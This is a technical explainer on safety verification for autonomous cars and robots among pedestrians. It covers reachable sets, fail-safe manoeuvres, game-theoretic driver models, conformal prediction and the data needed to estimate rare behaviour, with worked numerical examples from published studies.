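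Suppose the approaching car is travelling at 12 metres per second and can brake or accelerate at up to 5 metres per second squared. Pek and Althoff used this acceleration limit for other vehicles in the track tests reported in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*. After one second, the car has covered between 9.5 and 14.5 metres. After five seconds, it may have stopped after 14.4 metres or travelled as far as 122.5 metres.

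The next step removes behaviour that the law forbids. The rules come mainly from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which 78 countries have adopted. Drivers may not reverse along a lane, leave the road or change into a lane for oncoming traffic. They must keep a safe distance when they follow the automated car or merge in front of it. The model allows some speeding, up to 1.2 times the limit in the track tests. With a limit of 13.9 metres per second (50 kilometres per hour), the approaching car cannot exceed 16.7 metres per second, and its furthest position after five seconds drops from 122.5 metres to 81 metres.

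Pedestrians have their own rules. They may use crossings, and those already walking towards the road may cross it roughly at right angles. Those walking alongside the road may step onto a narrow strip at its edge. Where something blocks the car's view, Koschi adds phantom road users and predicts their movements in the same way.

The software starts with all physically possible behaviour and only removes what breaks a traffic rule. If a rule is missing, some unlawful behaviour stays in the set, so the method remains sound and the car is more cautious. A physical limit that is too tight is more serious because it excludes behaviour that can happen. The track tests capped pedestrians at 2 metres per second, a brisk walk, so their guarantee does not cover someone running.

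### Keeping a way out

Within a few seconds, the possible positions of other cars cover most of the road ahead, so the automated car can seldom prove that a long plan is safe. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020, reprinted in Koschi's thesis) therefore describes software that verifies only the first part of each plan, which lasts 0.6 seconds in the experiments. The software must also find a *fail-safe manoeuvre* that starts where the verified part ends and brings the car to a standstill somewhere safe, such as the right-hand lane well away from an intersection. Neither the verified part nor the fail-safe manoeuvre may touch any position in the other road users' predicted sets.

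If the software finds both, the car may drive the first part. Meanwhile, the car's ordinary planner proposes the next plan, and the software checks it. If the check fails, the car keeps to what the software has already verified, including the fail-safe manoeuvre if necessary, until a later check succeeds.

The proof is by induction. The car starts at rest in a safe place. It accepts a new plan only if the plan includes a verified route to another safe place, and if it rejects a plan, it still has the previous route. It therefore remains legally safe whatever the planner proposes, as long as other road users follow the rules.

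Part of the work is to calculate how much room the car needs behind the one in front. Let v be the automated car's speed and a its braking rate, let w and b be the same quantities for the car in front, and let δ be the automated car's reaction time. If the car in front can brake at least as hard as the automated one, the minimum gap is

v²/(2a) − w²/(2b) + vδ.

The first two terms are the two cars' braking distances. In the track tests, a was 4 metres per second squared, b was 5 and δ was 0.3 seconds. If both cars travel at 13.9 metres per second, the gap is 9 metres. If the car in front can brake at 8, which is realistic on a dry road, the gap becomes 16 metres. The automated car could probably also brake harder than 4, so the real danger is smaller than the difference suggests. However, a proof that uses the track-test settings does not cover a car in front that brakes at 8.

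The car can also swerve if the next lane is free. Pek and Althoff allow a sideways acceleration of up to 8 metres per second squared, which lets the car change lanes in about 1.2 seconds. In the example with both cars at 13.9 metres per second, the necessary gap is then only 3.8 metres.

Pek (2020), in *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification*, shows how this works in a merge, using a lane change in dense traffic recorded in Munich. At first, the driver approaching in the left-hand lane has no duty to leave room, because the automated car is not yet in that lane. That driver may lawfully accelerate to the speed limit, which could cause a collision if the automated car completed its lane change. The fail-safe manoeuvre is to swerve back into the right-hand lane, where the car behind still has to keep its distance, so the automated car can begin the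 merge without knowing how the approaching driver will respond. At the next check, 0.6 seconds later, the gap is still large enough, and the automated car completes the merge without using a fail-safe manoeuvre.

### Tests in recorded traffic

For the 2020 paper, Pek and colleagues recorded real traffic with a BMW 7 Series and later applied the method to the recordings. In one scenario, the car turned left across oncoming traffic and a cycle lane. In another, a pedestrian looking at a phone walked into the road. They repeated both scenarios with three planners. The first avoided the most likely movements of other road users, the second ignored other road users, and the third chose from a grid of possible paths.

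The car avoided collisions whichever of the three planners it used. At the left turn, the software could not rule out a collision with an oncoming vehicle before the cyclist had passed, so the car stopped at the intersection. It then turned ahead of the oncoming traffic. With the planner that ignored other road users, the car approached faster and braked at up to 6 metres per second squared, but it stood still for less than two seconds.

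In the pedestrian scenario, the same reckless planner needed constant correction but still averaged 6.36 metres per second, against 6.09 for the first planner, so the fail-safe layer did not make the car crawl. However, each scenario lasted only about ten seconds, and the people in it could not react to the automated car.

Pek and Althoff's track tests complement these results because they used a real car. In 127 experiments with foam dummies and simulated road users, the car remained safe even when its planner chose random speeds and made it weave from side to side.

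The researchers also studied how often the method would interfere with ordinary driving. A person drove a 17-kilometre route near Munich four times in afternoon commuter traffic. The researchers later checked whether it would have been safe to hold the driver's current steering and acceleration, with a fail-safe manoeuvre in reserve. They report the drive with the most interventions, in which 101 of 6,157 checks (1.64%) failed.

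| Cause of failed check | Number | Justified? |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the car in front | 26 | Yes |
| High uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 | Yes |
| Pedestrian suddenly entered the road | 3 | Yes |
| Right-of-way rules missing from the model | 33 | No |
| Optimisation software failed | 14 | No |
| Another car left the mapped road | 7 | No |

More than half of the interventions were needless. Most of these happened because the model had no right-of-way rules, so it included cases where other cars turned across the automated car's path when they should have waited. Adding those rules would make the car less cautious without weakening legal safety. The longest needless intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car from 13.6 to 8.9 metres per second.

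The 1.64% figure makes interventions seem rarer than they were. The software ran nearly five checks a second, so 101 failures in a 21-minute drive is about five a minute. Many probably came in clusters, like the seven caused by one car entering a parking area. An automated car would also drive differently from this person and might keep a larger gap.

### A driver who breaks a rule

Because people break traffic rules, the software checks for behaviour outside the predicted sets. If a driver changes lanes illegally, for example, the software adds illegal lane changes back to its prediction for that driver and looks for a new fail-safe manoeuvre. Its predictions for other drivers don't change.

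This helps with the driver's later actions, but the first violation may leave the car too little room to respond. Suppose both cars are travelling at 50 kilometres per hour when the other driver cuts in 3 metres ahead and brakes hard. The track-test settings require 9 metres to stop safely or 3.8 metres to swerve, so no new fail-safe manoeuvre exists. The car then continues with the old one, which assumed that nobody would cut in so closely. It may still avoid the collision or make it less severe, but the safety proof no longer applies.

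In the pedestrian scenario, the researchers avoided this problem by dropping the rule against walking into the road because the pedestrian was looking at a phone. They did this before the pedestrian broke the rule. Pek notes that a fatal accident could have occurred if the prediction had left out the possibility of the pedestrian walking into the road. Pek suggests that a separate predictive module could decide when to drop a rule. The car's safety would then depend on how well that module recognises people about to break a rule, and the worst-case approach was meant to avoid this kind of behavioural prediction.

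Pek and Althoff point out that after a collision, the proof can show that another road user broke the rules. That would matter in court, but it doesn't measure how often such collisions will happen. The following-distance rule is a particular concern because the swerve back in Pek's merge is safe only if the car behind has left enough room. In the commuter study, driving too close was the most common reason for a justified intervention. The 26 failed checks come from one driver and perhaps a few episodes, but that driver knew about the safety software and had instructions to drive normally.

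Later safety guarantees also depend on other road users behaving as assumed. *SanDRA* (2025) applies reachable sets and fail-safe manoeuvres to driving decisions made by a large language model, and its safety guarantee holds only while other road users follow the assumed traffic rules. *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) learns reachable sets online, aiming to make the car less cautious. A set learned from a driver's recent behaviour can be much smaller than the set of all lawful behaviour, but a proof based on it fails if the driver does something new.

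### Thinking a few steps ahead

The reachable set contains both of the approaching driver's options but doesn't indicate which is more likely. To predict the choice, suppose both drivers decide at the same moment whether to go or yield. If both go, they collide and each loses 10. If only one goes, that driver gains 2. A driver who yields gets 0, whatever the other does.

In a *level-k* model, a level-0 driver follows a simple rule without thinking about the other driver. A level-1 driver assumes the other is level 0 and chooses the best reply, a level-2 driver assumes the other is level 1, and so on. If level-0 drivers go, a level-1 driver yields to avoid a collision. A level-2 driver expects the other to yield, so it goes.

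A *cognitive hierarchy* model differs in what the higher levels believe. A level-2 driver expects a mixture of level-0 and level-1 drivers, in proportion to how common they are. The usual assumption is that levels follow a Poisson distribution. With a mean of 1.5, level-1 drivers are 1.5 times as common as level-0 drivers, so a level-2 driver gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Going is then worth

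0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × 2 = −2.8,

and the level-2 driver yields. The two models predict opposite actions from the same driver in the same situation.

Going is better than yielding only if the other driver goes with a probability below 1/6. A level-2 driver in the cognitive hierarchy expects a probability that low only if the mean level is above 5. With a mean of 1.5, level-2 drivers and those at higher levels all yield, because they expect at least 22% of other drivers to be level 0 and go.

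| Driver's level | Share of drivers | Level-k | Cognitive hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | Goes | Goes |
| 1 | 33% | Yields | Yields |
| 2 | 25% | Goes | Yields |
| 3 | 13% | Yields | Yields |
| 4 or higher | 7% | Goes if the level is even | Yields |

In total, 52% of drivers go in the level-k model and 22% in the cognitive hierarchy model. An automated car that always goes would collide at these same rates in this simplified merge. The rates differ only because drivers hold different beliefs about each other in the two models, since the payoffs and the share of drivers at each level are the same.

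Adding quantal response, in which drivers usually but not always choose the better action, narrows the difference between the two models without removing it. With λ = 0.5, the probability that a level-2 driver goes is about 0.72 under level-k and 0.19 under the cognitive hierarchy. Both models now allow either action, so a single observed merge cannot refute either.

The predictions also depend on the rule assumed for level-0 drivers. If level-0 drivers yield, every action in the level-k column reverses, while under the cognitive hierarchy level-1 drivers go and everyone else yields. A modeller therefore has to find out what drivers do when they are not thinking about each other, which is difficult to observe in traffic.

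### Testing cars against level-k traffic

*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Driver and Vehicle Interactions* (2016), by Li, Kolmanovsky, Girard and co-authors, describes a traffic simulator with level-k drivers, who reason at different levels, and uses it to test two control policies for an automated car. This improves on replaying recorded traffic because the simulated drivers respond to the car. For example, a driver may let the car in if it edges forward.

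Working out each driver's best reply takes a lot of computation when there are many cars. *Game-theoretic Modeling of Traffic in Unsignalized Intersection Network* (2019) therefore uses imitation learning to train a fast approximation to copy the level-k model's decisions. The approximation can be used to simulate many cars at many intersections without traffic lights, where drivers have to settle who goes first. The paper again uses two controllers for automated cars as test cases.

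Such a simulator can reveal faults that tests with passive traffic would miss, such as two cars each waiting for the other. However, its collision rates depend on the mix of levels and the choice of model. In the merge above, a controller that always goes would have more than twice as many collisions in level-k traffic as in cognitive-hierarchy traffic. A controller that always yields would have none in either, but it might never get into the lane. More simulations would make each estimate more precise without showing which model is closer to real traffic.

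### Comparing the models with real drivers

Recorded traffic can help researchers choose between models. Sarkar and Czarnecki, in *Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality* (2020), compared 25 game-theoretic models using 43,765 decisions by 3,913 road users at a busy urban intersection. The models are hierarchical because a driver first chooses a manoeuvre, such as waiting or turning, and then the steering and acceleration to carry it out. Two of the three families of models combine level-k reasoning with quantal response. The third adds quantal errors to a Nash equilibrium, in which each driver's choice is the best reply to the other's.

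The merge has three equilibria, so equilibrium alone does not predict what the drivers will do. In one, the first driver goes and the second yields, and in another they swap roles. In the third, each driver goes with probability 1/6, so both would go in one merge out of 36. A modeller has to add a reason for drivers to settle on one of these, such as a right-of-way rule.

*Generalized dynamic cognitive hierarchy models for strategic driving behavior* (2021) describes maxmax as the most promising of the simple rules for level-0 drivers that Sarkar and Czarnecki had compared with recorded driving. A maxmax driver picks the action with the best possible outcome. In the merge, this driver goes, because going could bring 2 and yielding always brings 0. A driver who looks at the worst possible outcome would yield. The result gives some support to the assumption that level-0 drivers go, although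 it comes from intersections.

The 2021 paper compares its own models with recordings from intersections in Canada and Germany, using the match rate, which is how often a model's action agrees with the driver's. Each driver has a type, which includes a *safety aspiration level*, roughly the margin of safety the driver wants. The type is a free parameter, so setting the driver's level of caution higher or lower can often make a model match the driver's action. The models fit less well for impatient drivers at left turns in Canada, who crept forward in a way that did not fit one consistent level of caution. Creeping is also common in merges, where drivers use it to find out whether the other driver will yield.

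A high match rate would be good evidence that a model can describe driving, but verification requires predicting what a driver will do. A model that matched 99% of the 43,765 decisions at the urban intersection would still miss about 440. If those included most of the decisions to take a dangerous gap, the model could estimate risk poorly despite fitting the data very well.

The same reasoning applies to pedestrians at crossings, with different payoffs. Suppose a pedestrian gains 2 by crossing first and loses 100 if the car does not stop. Crossing is worthwhile only if the probability that the car keeps going is below about 2%. Most pedestrians who think about the driver would therefore wait for a human driver who might not stop. If they learn, like the pedestrians at the kerb, that automated cars always stop, crossing becomes the better choice at every level above 0.

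### What a verifier can claim

Reachable sets support the claim that the car will not collide during a merge, provided that everyone obeys the modeled rules and the assumed physical limits and sensor ranges are correct. The claim holds whether the other driver reasons as the level-k model or the cognitive hierarchy model describes. In Pek's merge, the approaching driver may lawfully accelerate or hold back, so the reachable set contains both models' predictions.

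With a level-k or cognitive hierarchy model, a verifier can claim a collision rate for a stated population of drivers. In the simplified merge, the rate would be 52% or 22% for a car that always goes. A verifier who is unsure which model is right could report the higher rate as a bound, but it would cover only these two models with this mix of levels. If any mix is allowed, every driver could choose to go, and the bound returns to 100%.

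The two approaches work well together when probabilistic models are used to propose plans and worst-case models to check their safety. In the 2020 tests, two of the planners based their plans on the most likely behaviour of other road users, and the fail-safe layer checked whether the car could safely follow them. A level-k model could make the predictions instead. If it wrongly predicted that the approaching driver would yield, the car would begin to merge and then swerve back. This would delay the car by a few seconds and make the ride less comfortable, but it would still be safe as long as the driver behind in the right-hand lane kept a proper distance.

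Legal safety also bounds the probability of a collision. If the other assumptions hold, a collision can happen only when somebody breaks a rule in the model, so it is at most as likely as such a violation. If one merge in 10,000 involves a violation, the risk of a collision is at most one in 10,000 per merge, and probably lower because the car can often still avoid the other driver. The rate of violations cannot be derived from traffic law. To estimate it, a level-k model would have to reproduce how often people drive illegally, which is harder than predicting who goes first.

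## A robot moving among pedestrians

Traffic law rules out much of what another driver might do, but it hardly constrains people in a cafeteria or a corridor, who can turn, stop or step sideways at any moment. If a robot guards against too many of these movements, the regions where people might be grow until they cover the floor, and the planner finds no safe path. The robot then stops or makes a long, needless detour. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described this in 2010 and called it the *freezing robot problem*.

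### Why better predictions are not enough

Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that predicting each person more precisely cannot keep a robot moving once a crowd is dense enough. Even with a perfect forecast of where everyone will walk, the robot's path must fit into the floor space they leave free. Each additional person takes up more of that space, so the best remaining path gets worse until there is none. Uncertainty about the forecast further increases the space the robot has to avoid.

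Even three friends walking shoulder to shoulder down a corridor may leave no gap, so a robot that takes their paths as fixed has to retreat or squeeze along the wall. A human pedestrian would keep walking, and the friends would move apart. The robot's forecast misses this response because it is accurate only for people who ignore the robot.

Trautman therefore predicts the robot and the people together:

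p(all paths) ∝ ψ(all paths) · p₀(robot's path) · p₁(first person's path) · p₂(second person's path) · …

Each p is a forecast for one agent alone. The factor ψ lowers the probability of any combination of paths in which two agents come close to each other. The planner finds the most probable combination, and the robot follows its own path in it. In the corridor, that combination may be one where the friends part and the robot passes between them. Trautman rejected a simpler model in which people always give way, because it would make the robot dangerously aggressive. If somebody doesn't make room, the observations of that person gradually outweigh the expectation of cooperation, and the robot goes around.

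Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, tested the idea in a university cafeteria at lunchtime, over 488 runs of six metres each. They counted a run as unsafe if the robot came within a metre of someone, neither was getting out of the way, and the operator had to stop the robot. A planner that predicted people independently of the robot was unsafe in 63% of its runs, often because it crept along the walls. The best cooperative planner was unsafe in 19%. A third planner drove straight ahead at whatever speed was safe for the next half-second. It was always safe but could not get through crowds denser than 0.55 people per square metre.

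The independent planner also faced denser crowds than the cooperative one. If both had faced the same mix of densities, the cooperative planner's figure would have been about 32%, so its advantage was roughly twofold. That is still large, although the results for the densest crowds come from very few runs. The cooperative planner also assumes that people will cooperate, and they may not. In one run, a patron saw the robot turning on the spot to look for a way past and kept moving to stay in front of it.

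### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* is a method from control theory for computing reachable sets in continuous time. It gives every point in space a number, which is negative where the person could be, zero on the edge of that region and positive outside it. At the start, only points at or near the person's current position have negative numbers. A partial differential equation then moves the edge outwards as fast as any allowed action could carry the person. For someone who can walk in any direction at speed v, the region after t seconds is a disc of radius vt around the starting point.

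Engineers can also work backwards from a collision to find the set of positions from which another agent could force one whatever the robot does. Outside that set, the robot can stay safe if it takes the best evasive action as soon as it reaches the edge. Shih (2019), in *Predicting Stochastic Human Forward Reachable Sets Based on Learned Human Behavior*, notes that this worst-case analysis is often too conservative for real use.

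*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a small quadcopter flying in a room 3.66 metres square while a person walks there at about one metre per second. From the centre of the room, the person can reach any corner in 2.6 seconds, so the disc of positions they could reach soon covers the whole floor. The quadcopter flies at no more than 0.25 metres per second in each direction, so anyone who chased it would catch it. The worst-case analysis correctly finds that no position in the room is safe, but that result doesn't help in planning a flight.

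### Widening the forecast when the model fails

Fisac and colleagues start from the quantal response formula, with a utility that penalises the length of the walk to a goal. They treat the formula's parameter λ as a measure of how well the model is working rather than how rational the person is. Somebody who swerves around spilled coffee is behaving sensibly, but seems irrational if the robot's map does not include the spill. Whether the person is irrational or the model is missing something, the forecast is poor, and lowering λ spreads the predicted probability over more directions.

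The software assigns a probability to each of about ten values of λ and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule whenever the person moves. A simple example has just two values, 10 and 0.05, and a person with a distant goal who can take one-metre steps in any of eight directions. With λ = 10, the model gives a step straight at the goal a probability of 0.90 and a step 45 degrees to one side 0.05. With λ = 0.05, both have a probability of about 0.13. If the two values start out equally probable, one straight step raises the probability of the high value to 87%. If the person instead takes two steps at 45 degrees, it falls from 50% to 12%, and the forecast probability of a straight step next is only 23%.

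The planner models the person's motion probabilistically and rejects any point on a route where the probability of a collision exceeds 1%. For the quadcopter's own motion, it uses a worst-case bound from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which gives a box around the planned position that the real aircraft never leaves.

The 1% limit applies to each moment, and the risk over a whole flight can be higher. If ten moments each carried an independent risk of 1%, the total would be 9.6%. The planner uses the highest risk at any single moment as its estimate for the flight, which Fisac and colleagues acknowledge is optimistic. The figure of 9.6% is probably too pessimistic, because real risks at neighbouring moments overlap a good deal and the planner keeps revising the route, but the planner's estimate still does not prove that the risk over the flight stays within 1%.

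The test used 48 recorded walks by 16 people, with a simulated quadcopter flying around each recording. When people walked straight to a goal that the model included, adjusting λ made little difference. When they had to avoid a coffee spill missing from the robot's map, the adaptive version almost always kept a safe distance and finished sooner than the versions with λ fixed at 10 or at 0.05, which came closer to people. When people walked to a goal missing from the model, all three versions kept similar distances, but the adaptive one finished several seconds sooner. The recorded people could not react to the quadcopter, and the method assumes that real people do not react either.

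The least confident version was not the most cautious. One likely reason is that a very low λ describes a person who picks a new direction at random at every step. Such a person mostly wanders near the starting point. With eight directions, the chance of taking five steps in a row in one particular direction is about 0.00003, far below the 1% threshold. But a person walking to a goal that the robot's model lacks does move this way. Lowering λ widens the forecast, but the forecast can still leave out purposeful movement in an unexpected direction.

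*Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to several people. The software runs on a graphics processor and updates the forecast about 125 times a second for one person and 11 times a second for five. In a room of 9.6 by 5.4 metres, the forecasts filled most of the free space and the robot became too cautious, much as one would expect from Trautman's argument. The researchers therefore gave fast movement almost no probability whenever the camera showed a person standing still. This frees up floor space, but the forecast is then wrong for a person who suddenly sets off. The researchers also observed near-misses, which they attribute to tracking errors and mismatches between the model and real behaviour, and noticed that people often adjusted to the robot's movements.

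### Treating every likely action as a worst case

Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019), in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*, rely less on the fitted model, using it only to separate likely actions from unlikely ones. They then assume the person may take whichever likely action is worst.

In their main example, the model says that a person is walking to one of two goals. For each goal, the person's heading follows a normal distribution centred on the goal's direction, with a standard deviation of 45 degrees. If the software gives the first goal a probability p, the probability density of a heading u is

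P(u) = p · N₁(u) + (1 − p) · N₂(u),

where N₁ and N₂ are the distributions for the two goals. The method discards every heading whose density is below a threshold δ. It then moves the simulated person along all the remaining headings, ignoring which of them are more probable. For each heading it also updates p by Bayes' rule, as if the robot had seen the person go that way, because the new p determines which headings pass the threshold next.

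The Hamilton-Jacobi equation does this continuously for every combination of position and p. The method then drops the values of p and keeps the set of positions, which the robot's planned route must avoid. With δ = 0, the set contains every position to which the model assigns a nonzero probability, and raising δ shrinks the set.

Bansal and colleagues tested this with a person who walked straight to a goal that was missing from the model, midway between the two known goals. They first used an ordinary Bayesian predictor, which calculates the probability of each future position and ignores the least likely ones. The predictor gave too little probability to the positions straight ahead of the person, and the robot collided with the person. The robot passed safely when it used the thresholded set. They report that experiments with a real wheeled robot and a human participant confirmed these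 results. The results cover only one scenario, so they don't give a failure rate for either method.

The collision happens because small improbabilities multiply. Suppose the two known goals lie 45 degrees to the left and right. Walking straight ahead then has a density of about 0.31 per radian, whatever the value of p, so it exceeds a threshold of 0.2. But the Bayesian predictor also combines successive steps. Over nine independent steps, the average heading of a person bound for the left-hand goal has a standard deviation of 15 degrees. An average heading of straight ahead is three standard deviations from that goal's direction, which has a probability of about 0.001. The same is true of the right-hand goal, so the predictor treats the middle of the room as nearly empty.

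### When the guarantee holds

Let P*(u) be the true density of the person's actions. The guarantee requires that, for every action u,

if P*(u) ≥ δ, then P(u) ≥ δ.

In words, every action that is likely enough in reality must also be likely enough according to the robot's model. The predicted set then contains every position the person can reach through actions that each satisfy P*(u) ≥ δ. Bansal and colleagues state this condition for the moment of prediction. Since p changes along each simulated path, a step-by-step proof also needs the condition to hold for later values of p.

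The model does not have to be accurate, but the condition is strict enough to fail even for a person walking to one of the modeled goals. With the goals again at 45 degrees, δ = 0.2 and p = 0.5, the condition holds at the start for a person walking up the middle whose heading varies around straight ahead by the same 45 degrees. It fails for a person going to the right-hand goal. That person's likely headings extend 61 degrees to either side of the goal's direction, but the robot's set stops at about 33 degrees on the outer side because half of the probability belongs to the other goal. The person takes one of the missing headings about 15% of the time. A lower threshold would include them, but it would also enlarge the set and make the robot more cautious.

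A person who takes an action below the threshold may leave the predicted set, and the guarantee then no longer covers the robot's current plan. The robot can compute a new set from the person's new position, but it may already be too close. The guarantee also doesn't give the probability that a person will leave the set. With δ = 0.2 and a spread of 45 degrees, even someone who follows the model perfectly takes a below-threshold heading 17% of the time. Many of these headings keep the person inside the set, because combinations of likely headings often lead to the same place. As with drivers who break traffic rules, bounding the risk requires estimating how often people leave the set.

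### How long it takes to recognise a purposeful walker

The same calculation can show how soon a robot will be able to tell how a pedestrian tends to walk. Bansal and colleagues considered a purposeful walker, whose heading varies from straight ahead with a standard deviation of 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), and an erratic one, who moves in random directions. The software starts with a probability of 0.1 that the person is purposeful, and the calculation gives the time this probability takes to reach 0.9 if the person really is.

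The robot takes between 3.2 and 11.2 seconds to recognise a person whose behaviour passes the threshold, here 0.3. Recognition is fastest when the person walks exactly straight, because an erratic person would rarely do so. It is slowest when the person keeps to a heading 15 degrees off, the least informative behaviour that still passes. Behaviour below the threshold could delay recognition further. At one metre per second, a person walks about 11 metres in 11.2 seconds, so in many rooms the encounter would be over before the robot could count on recognising them.

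If there is enough time, a planner can guard against every possibility until the longest recognition time has passed, and only then commit to a plan. Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, simulated this for an automated car turning left while an oncoming driver either went straight or turned.

| Planner | Initial belief about the driver | Distance left to goal | Smallest gap between cars |
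|---|---|---|---|
| Guards against both throughout | Not used | 6.88 m | 0.73 m |
| Commits after 0.33 seconds | Wrong | 5.13 m | −1.55 m |
| Commits after 0.33 seconds | Even | 6.10 m | −0.76 m |
| Commits after longest recognition time | Wrong | 5.25 m | 0.54 m |
| Commits after longest recognition time | Even | 3.42 m | 0.55 m |

The figures are averages, and a negative gap means the cars overlapped. Waiting for the longest recognition time kept most of the gap and let the car get further than guarding against both possibilities throughout. But the gaps varied between runs by more than their averages, so the table doesn't show that every run was safe.

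### Conformal prediction and people who react

*Conformal prediction* uses a predictor's past errors to bound its next one, without modelling how people decide. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025) explain the basic version in *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation*. An engineer runs any predictor of where people will walk on n recorded walks and sorts its errors by size. For a permitted failure rate α, the engineer picks the error at position (n + 1)(1 − α) in the list, rounded up. With 99 walks and α = 0.05, this is the 95th smallest. A circle with that radius around the next predicted position contains the person with a probability of at least 95%, because the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking.

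The proof requires the new walk to be *exchangeable* with the recorded ones, meaning that their order carries no information. It also requires enough recorded walks, at least 9,999 for a failure rate of one in 10,000.

Using the circle can break this assumption because the robot then drives differently from the one in the recordings. People respond to the change, so their walks no longer come from the same distribution. Recording new walks gives a new radius, which changes the robot's driving again. An adaptive version of conformal prediction adjusts the radius as data arrive, but Huang and colleagues point out that its guarantee applies to the average over a long run, so the method may need a long warm-up period around real people.

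Their own method uses a behavioural model to simulate how a crowd would react to the robot's current plan, computes the radius from the simulated walks, revises the plan and repeats. The resulting guarantee covers people who react as the simulated ones do. Binny (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, also alternates between planning and recalibration, and gives conditions under which the process converges. In simulations with two and three agents, the method raised success rates by up to 9.6% over other conformal methods. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026) combines a related technique with a safety filter that makes the robot more cautious when human behaviour is more uncertain.

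A safety guarantee can still hold when people react to the robot, provided there is a limit on how strongly they react. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, assume that changing the robot's controls by d moves a person's path by at most K · d. They begin with a radius already known to be safe, such as two metres. After running that plan many times, they compute a new radius from the observed errors and add K · d to cover the next change of plan. If the errors give a radius of 1.2 metres and the next plan could shift people by 0.6 metres, the robot uses 1.8 metres. The guarantee holds for every round, including those before the process settles.

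This takes a lot of data because each round needs fresh observations. For 99% confidence that the failure rate is at most 5%, the formula requires at least 922 runs before each change of plan.

The limit K is harder to justify. A pedestrian at a kerb may wait for a car at one speed and cross in front of a slightly slower one. A tiny change in the car's plan can then change the pedestrian's position by several metres, which no moderate value of K covers. A value large enough to be sound could produce a radius that covers the whole road, leaving the car no safe way past.

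## Estimating rare human behaviour from driving and crowd data

Behavioural models of pilots, drivers and pedestrians must assign probabilities to actions that seldom appear in recordings. People move safely nearly all the time, so even a large recording contains few or no examples of the actions that cause accidents, which lie in the *tail* of the distribution.

### Forecasts of motorway drivers

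Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021), in *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty*, measured how far into the tail such forecasts stay accurate. They used highD, a dataset of vehicle paths filmed by drone over German motorways. Each model took two seconds of a car's path, along with the positions and speeds of the cars around it, and forecast a region that should contain the car's next eight seconds of movement with probability 1 − δ. A car that leaves its region counts as a violation, so accurate forecasts should have a violation rate of δ.

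Cheng and colleagues deliberately made the test easy. They trained the models only on situations that closely matched the test cases and gave them the lane each car would end up in. They also checked only the first two seconds of each forecast, because a real planner would soon make a new forecast.

Gaussian forecasts, which model drivers' variation around a typical path as a bell curve, were reliable only down to a δ of about 0.01. For rarer behaviour, the predicted probabilities were often wrong by several orders of magnitude. Mixtures of up to four bell curves did no better at low δ. Quantal response has the same weakness if a driver's utility falls with the squared distance from the best path, because the formula then gives a bell curve too.

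A curve can fit well in the middle and fail in the tail. Suppose 99% of drivers drift from the centre of their path with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, and the other 1%, who are looking at their phones, drift with a standard deviation of 0.6 metres. A single bell curve with the same overall spread predicts that 5.4% of drivers will be more than 0.4 metres off, close to the true figure of 5.0%. For a drift of more than 1.2 metres, which might put the car in the next lane, the curve predicts one driver in 130 million, when the true figure is one in 2,200.

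Most published planners that rely on such forecasts allow a violation probability δ of 0.001 or more. A car that is safe with probability 0.999 over each ten-second period would average one violation every 1,000 periods, or a little under three hours of driving. Cheng and colleagues put the equivalent figure for human drivers below one in 10 million and argue that automated cars need one in 100 million, which allows one violation in about 32 years of continuous driving.

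This comparison is somewhat too strict, because a car that leaves its predicted region does not necessarily hit anything. If only one violation in 1,000 led to a collision, a δ of 0.00001 would be enough. But justifying that δ would require an estimate of the fraction, which also depends on rare behaviour.

Very low values of δ also bring back the overly large regions that behavioural models were meant to avoid. At a δ of about one in 10 million, the Gaussian region for a car staying in its lane spread into the lanes on either side, because drivers occasionally swerve. An automated car that had to avoid the whole region could rarely drive alongside another car.

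### The rule of three

A modeller can count violations directly instead of assuming a bell curve. The count is often zero, in which case the *rule of three* gives the highest probability of a violation that is still reasonably consistent with observing none.

Let p be the probability of a violation in one trial. The chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

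(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n.

Lowering the bound to one in 100 million requires 300 million trials without a violation. If each trial lasts ten seconds, that is 95 years of continuous driving, or about 83 million kilometres at 100 kilometres per hour. One violation raises the requirement to about 474 million trials.

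The trials also have to be independent, but successive ten-second periods with the same driver are not. A thousand periods with one sober driver provide little evidence about drunk drivers, so the effective number of trials may be much smaller than the number of periods.

Cheng and colleagues estimate that far more data is needed. They fitted regions that contain a chosen share of the recorded paths, without assuming any particular distribution, and found that the smallest δ they could estimate accurately was inversely proportional to the amount of data. Extrapolating to a δ of one in 100 million gives a requirement of trillions of kilometres of driving. People in the United States drove about 5 trillion kilometres in total in 2018. The extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude, but it agrees with a theoretical lower bound on the data that any such method needs.

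The requirement is thousands of times larger than 83 million kilometres because the rule of three tests a single region chosen in advance, while Cheng and colleagues also had to learn the region's shape from data. The right shape depends on the traffic around the car, so each kind of situation needs its own examples. Where they had 40,000 paths from matching situations, another method gave a δ of about one in 10,000, close to the 3/40,000 that the rule of three would give.

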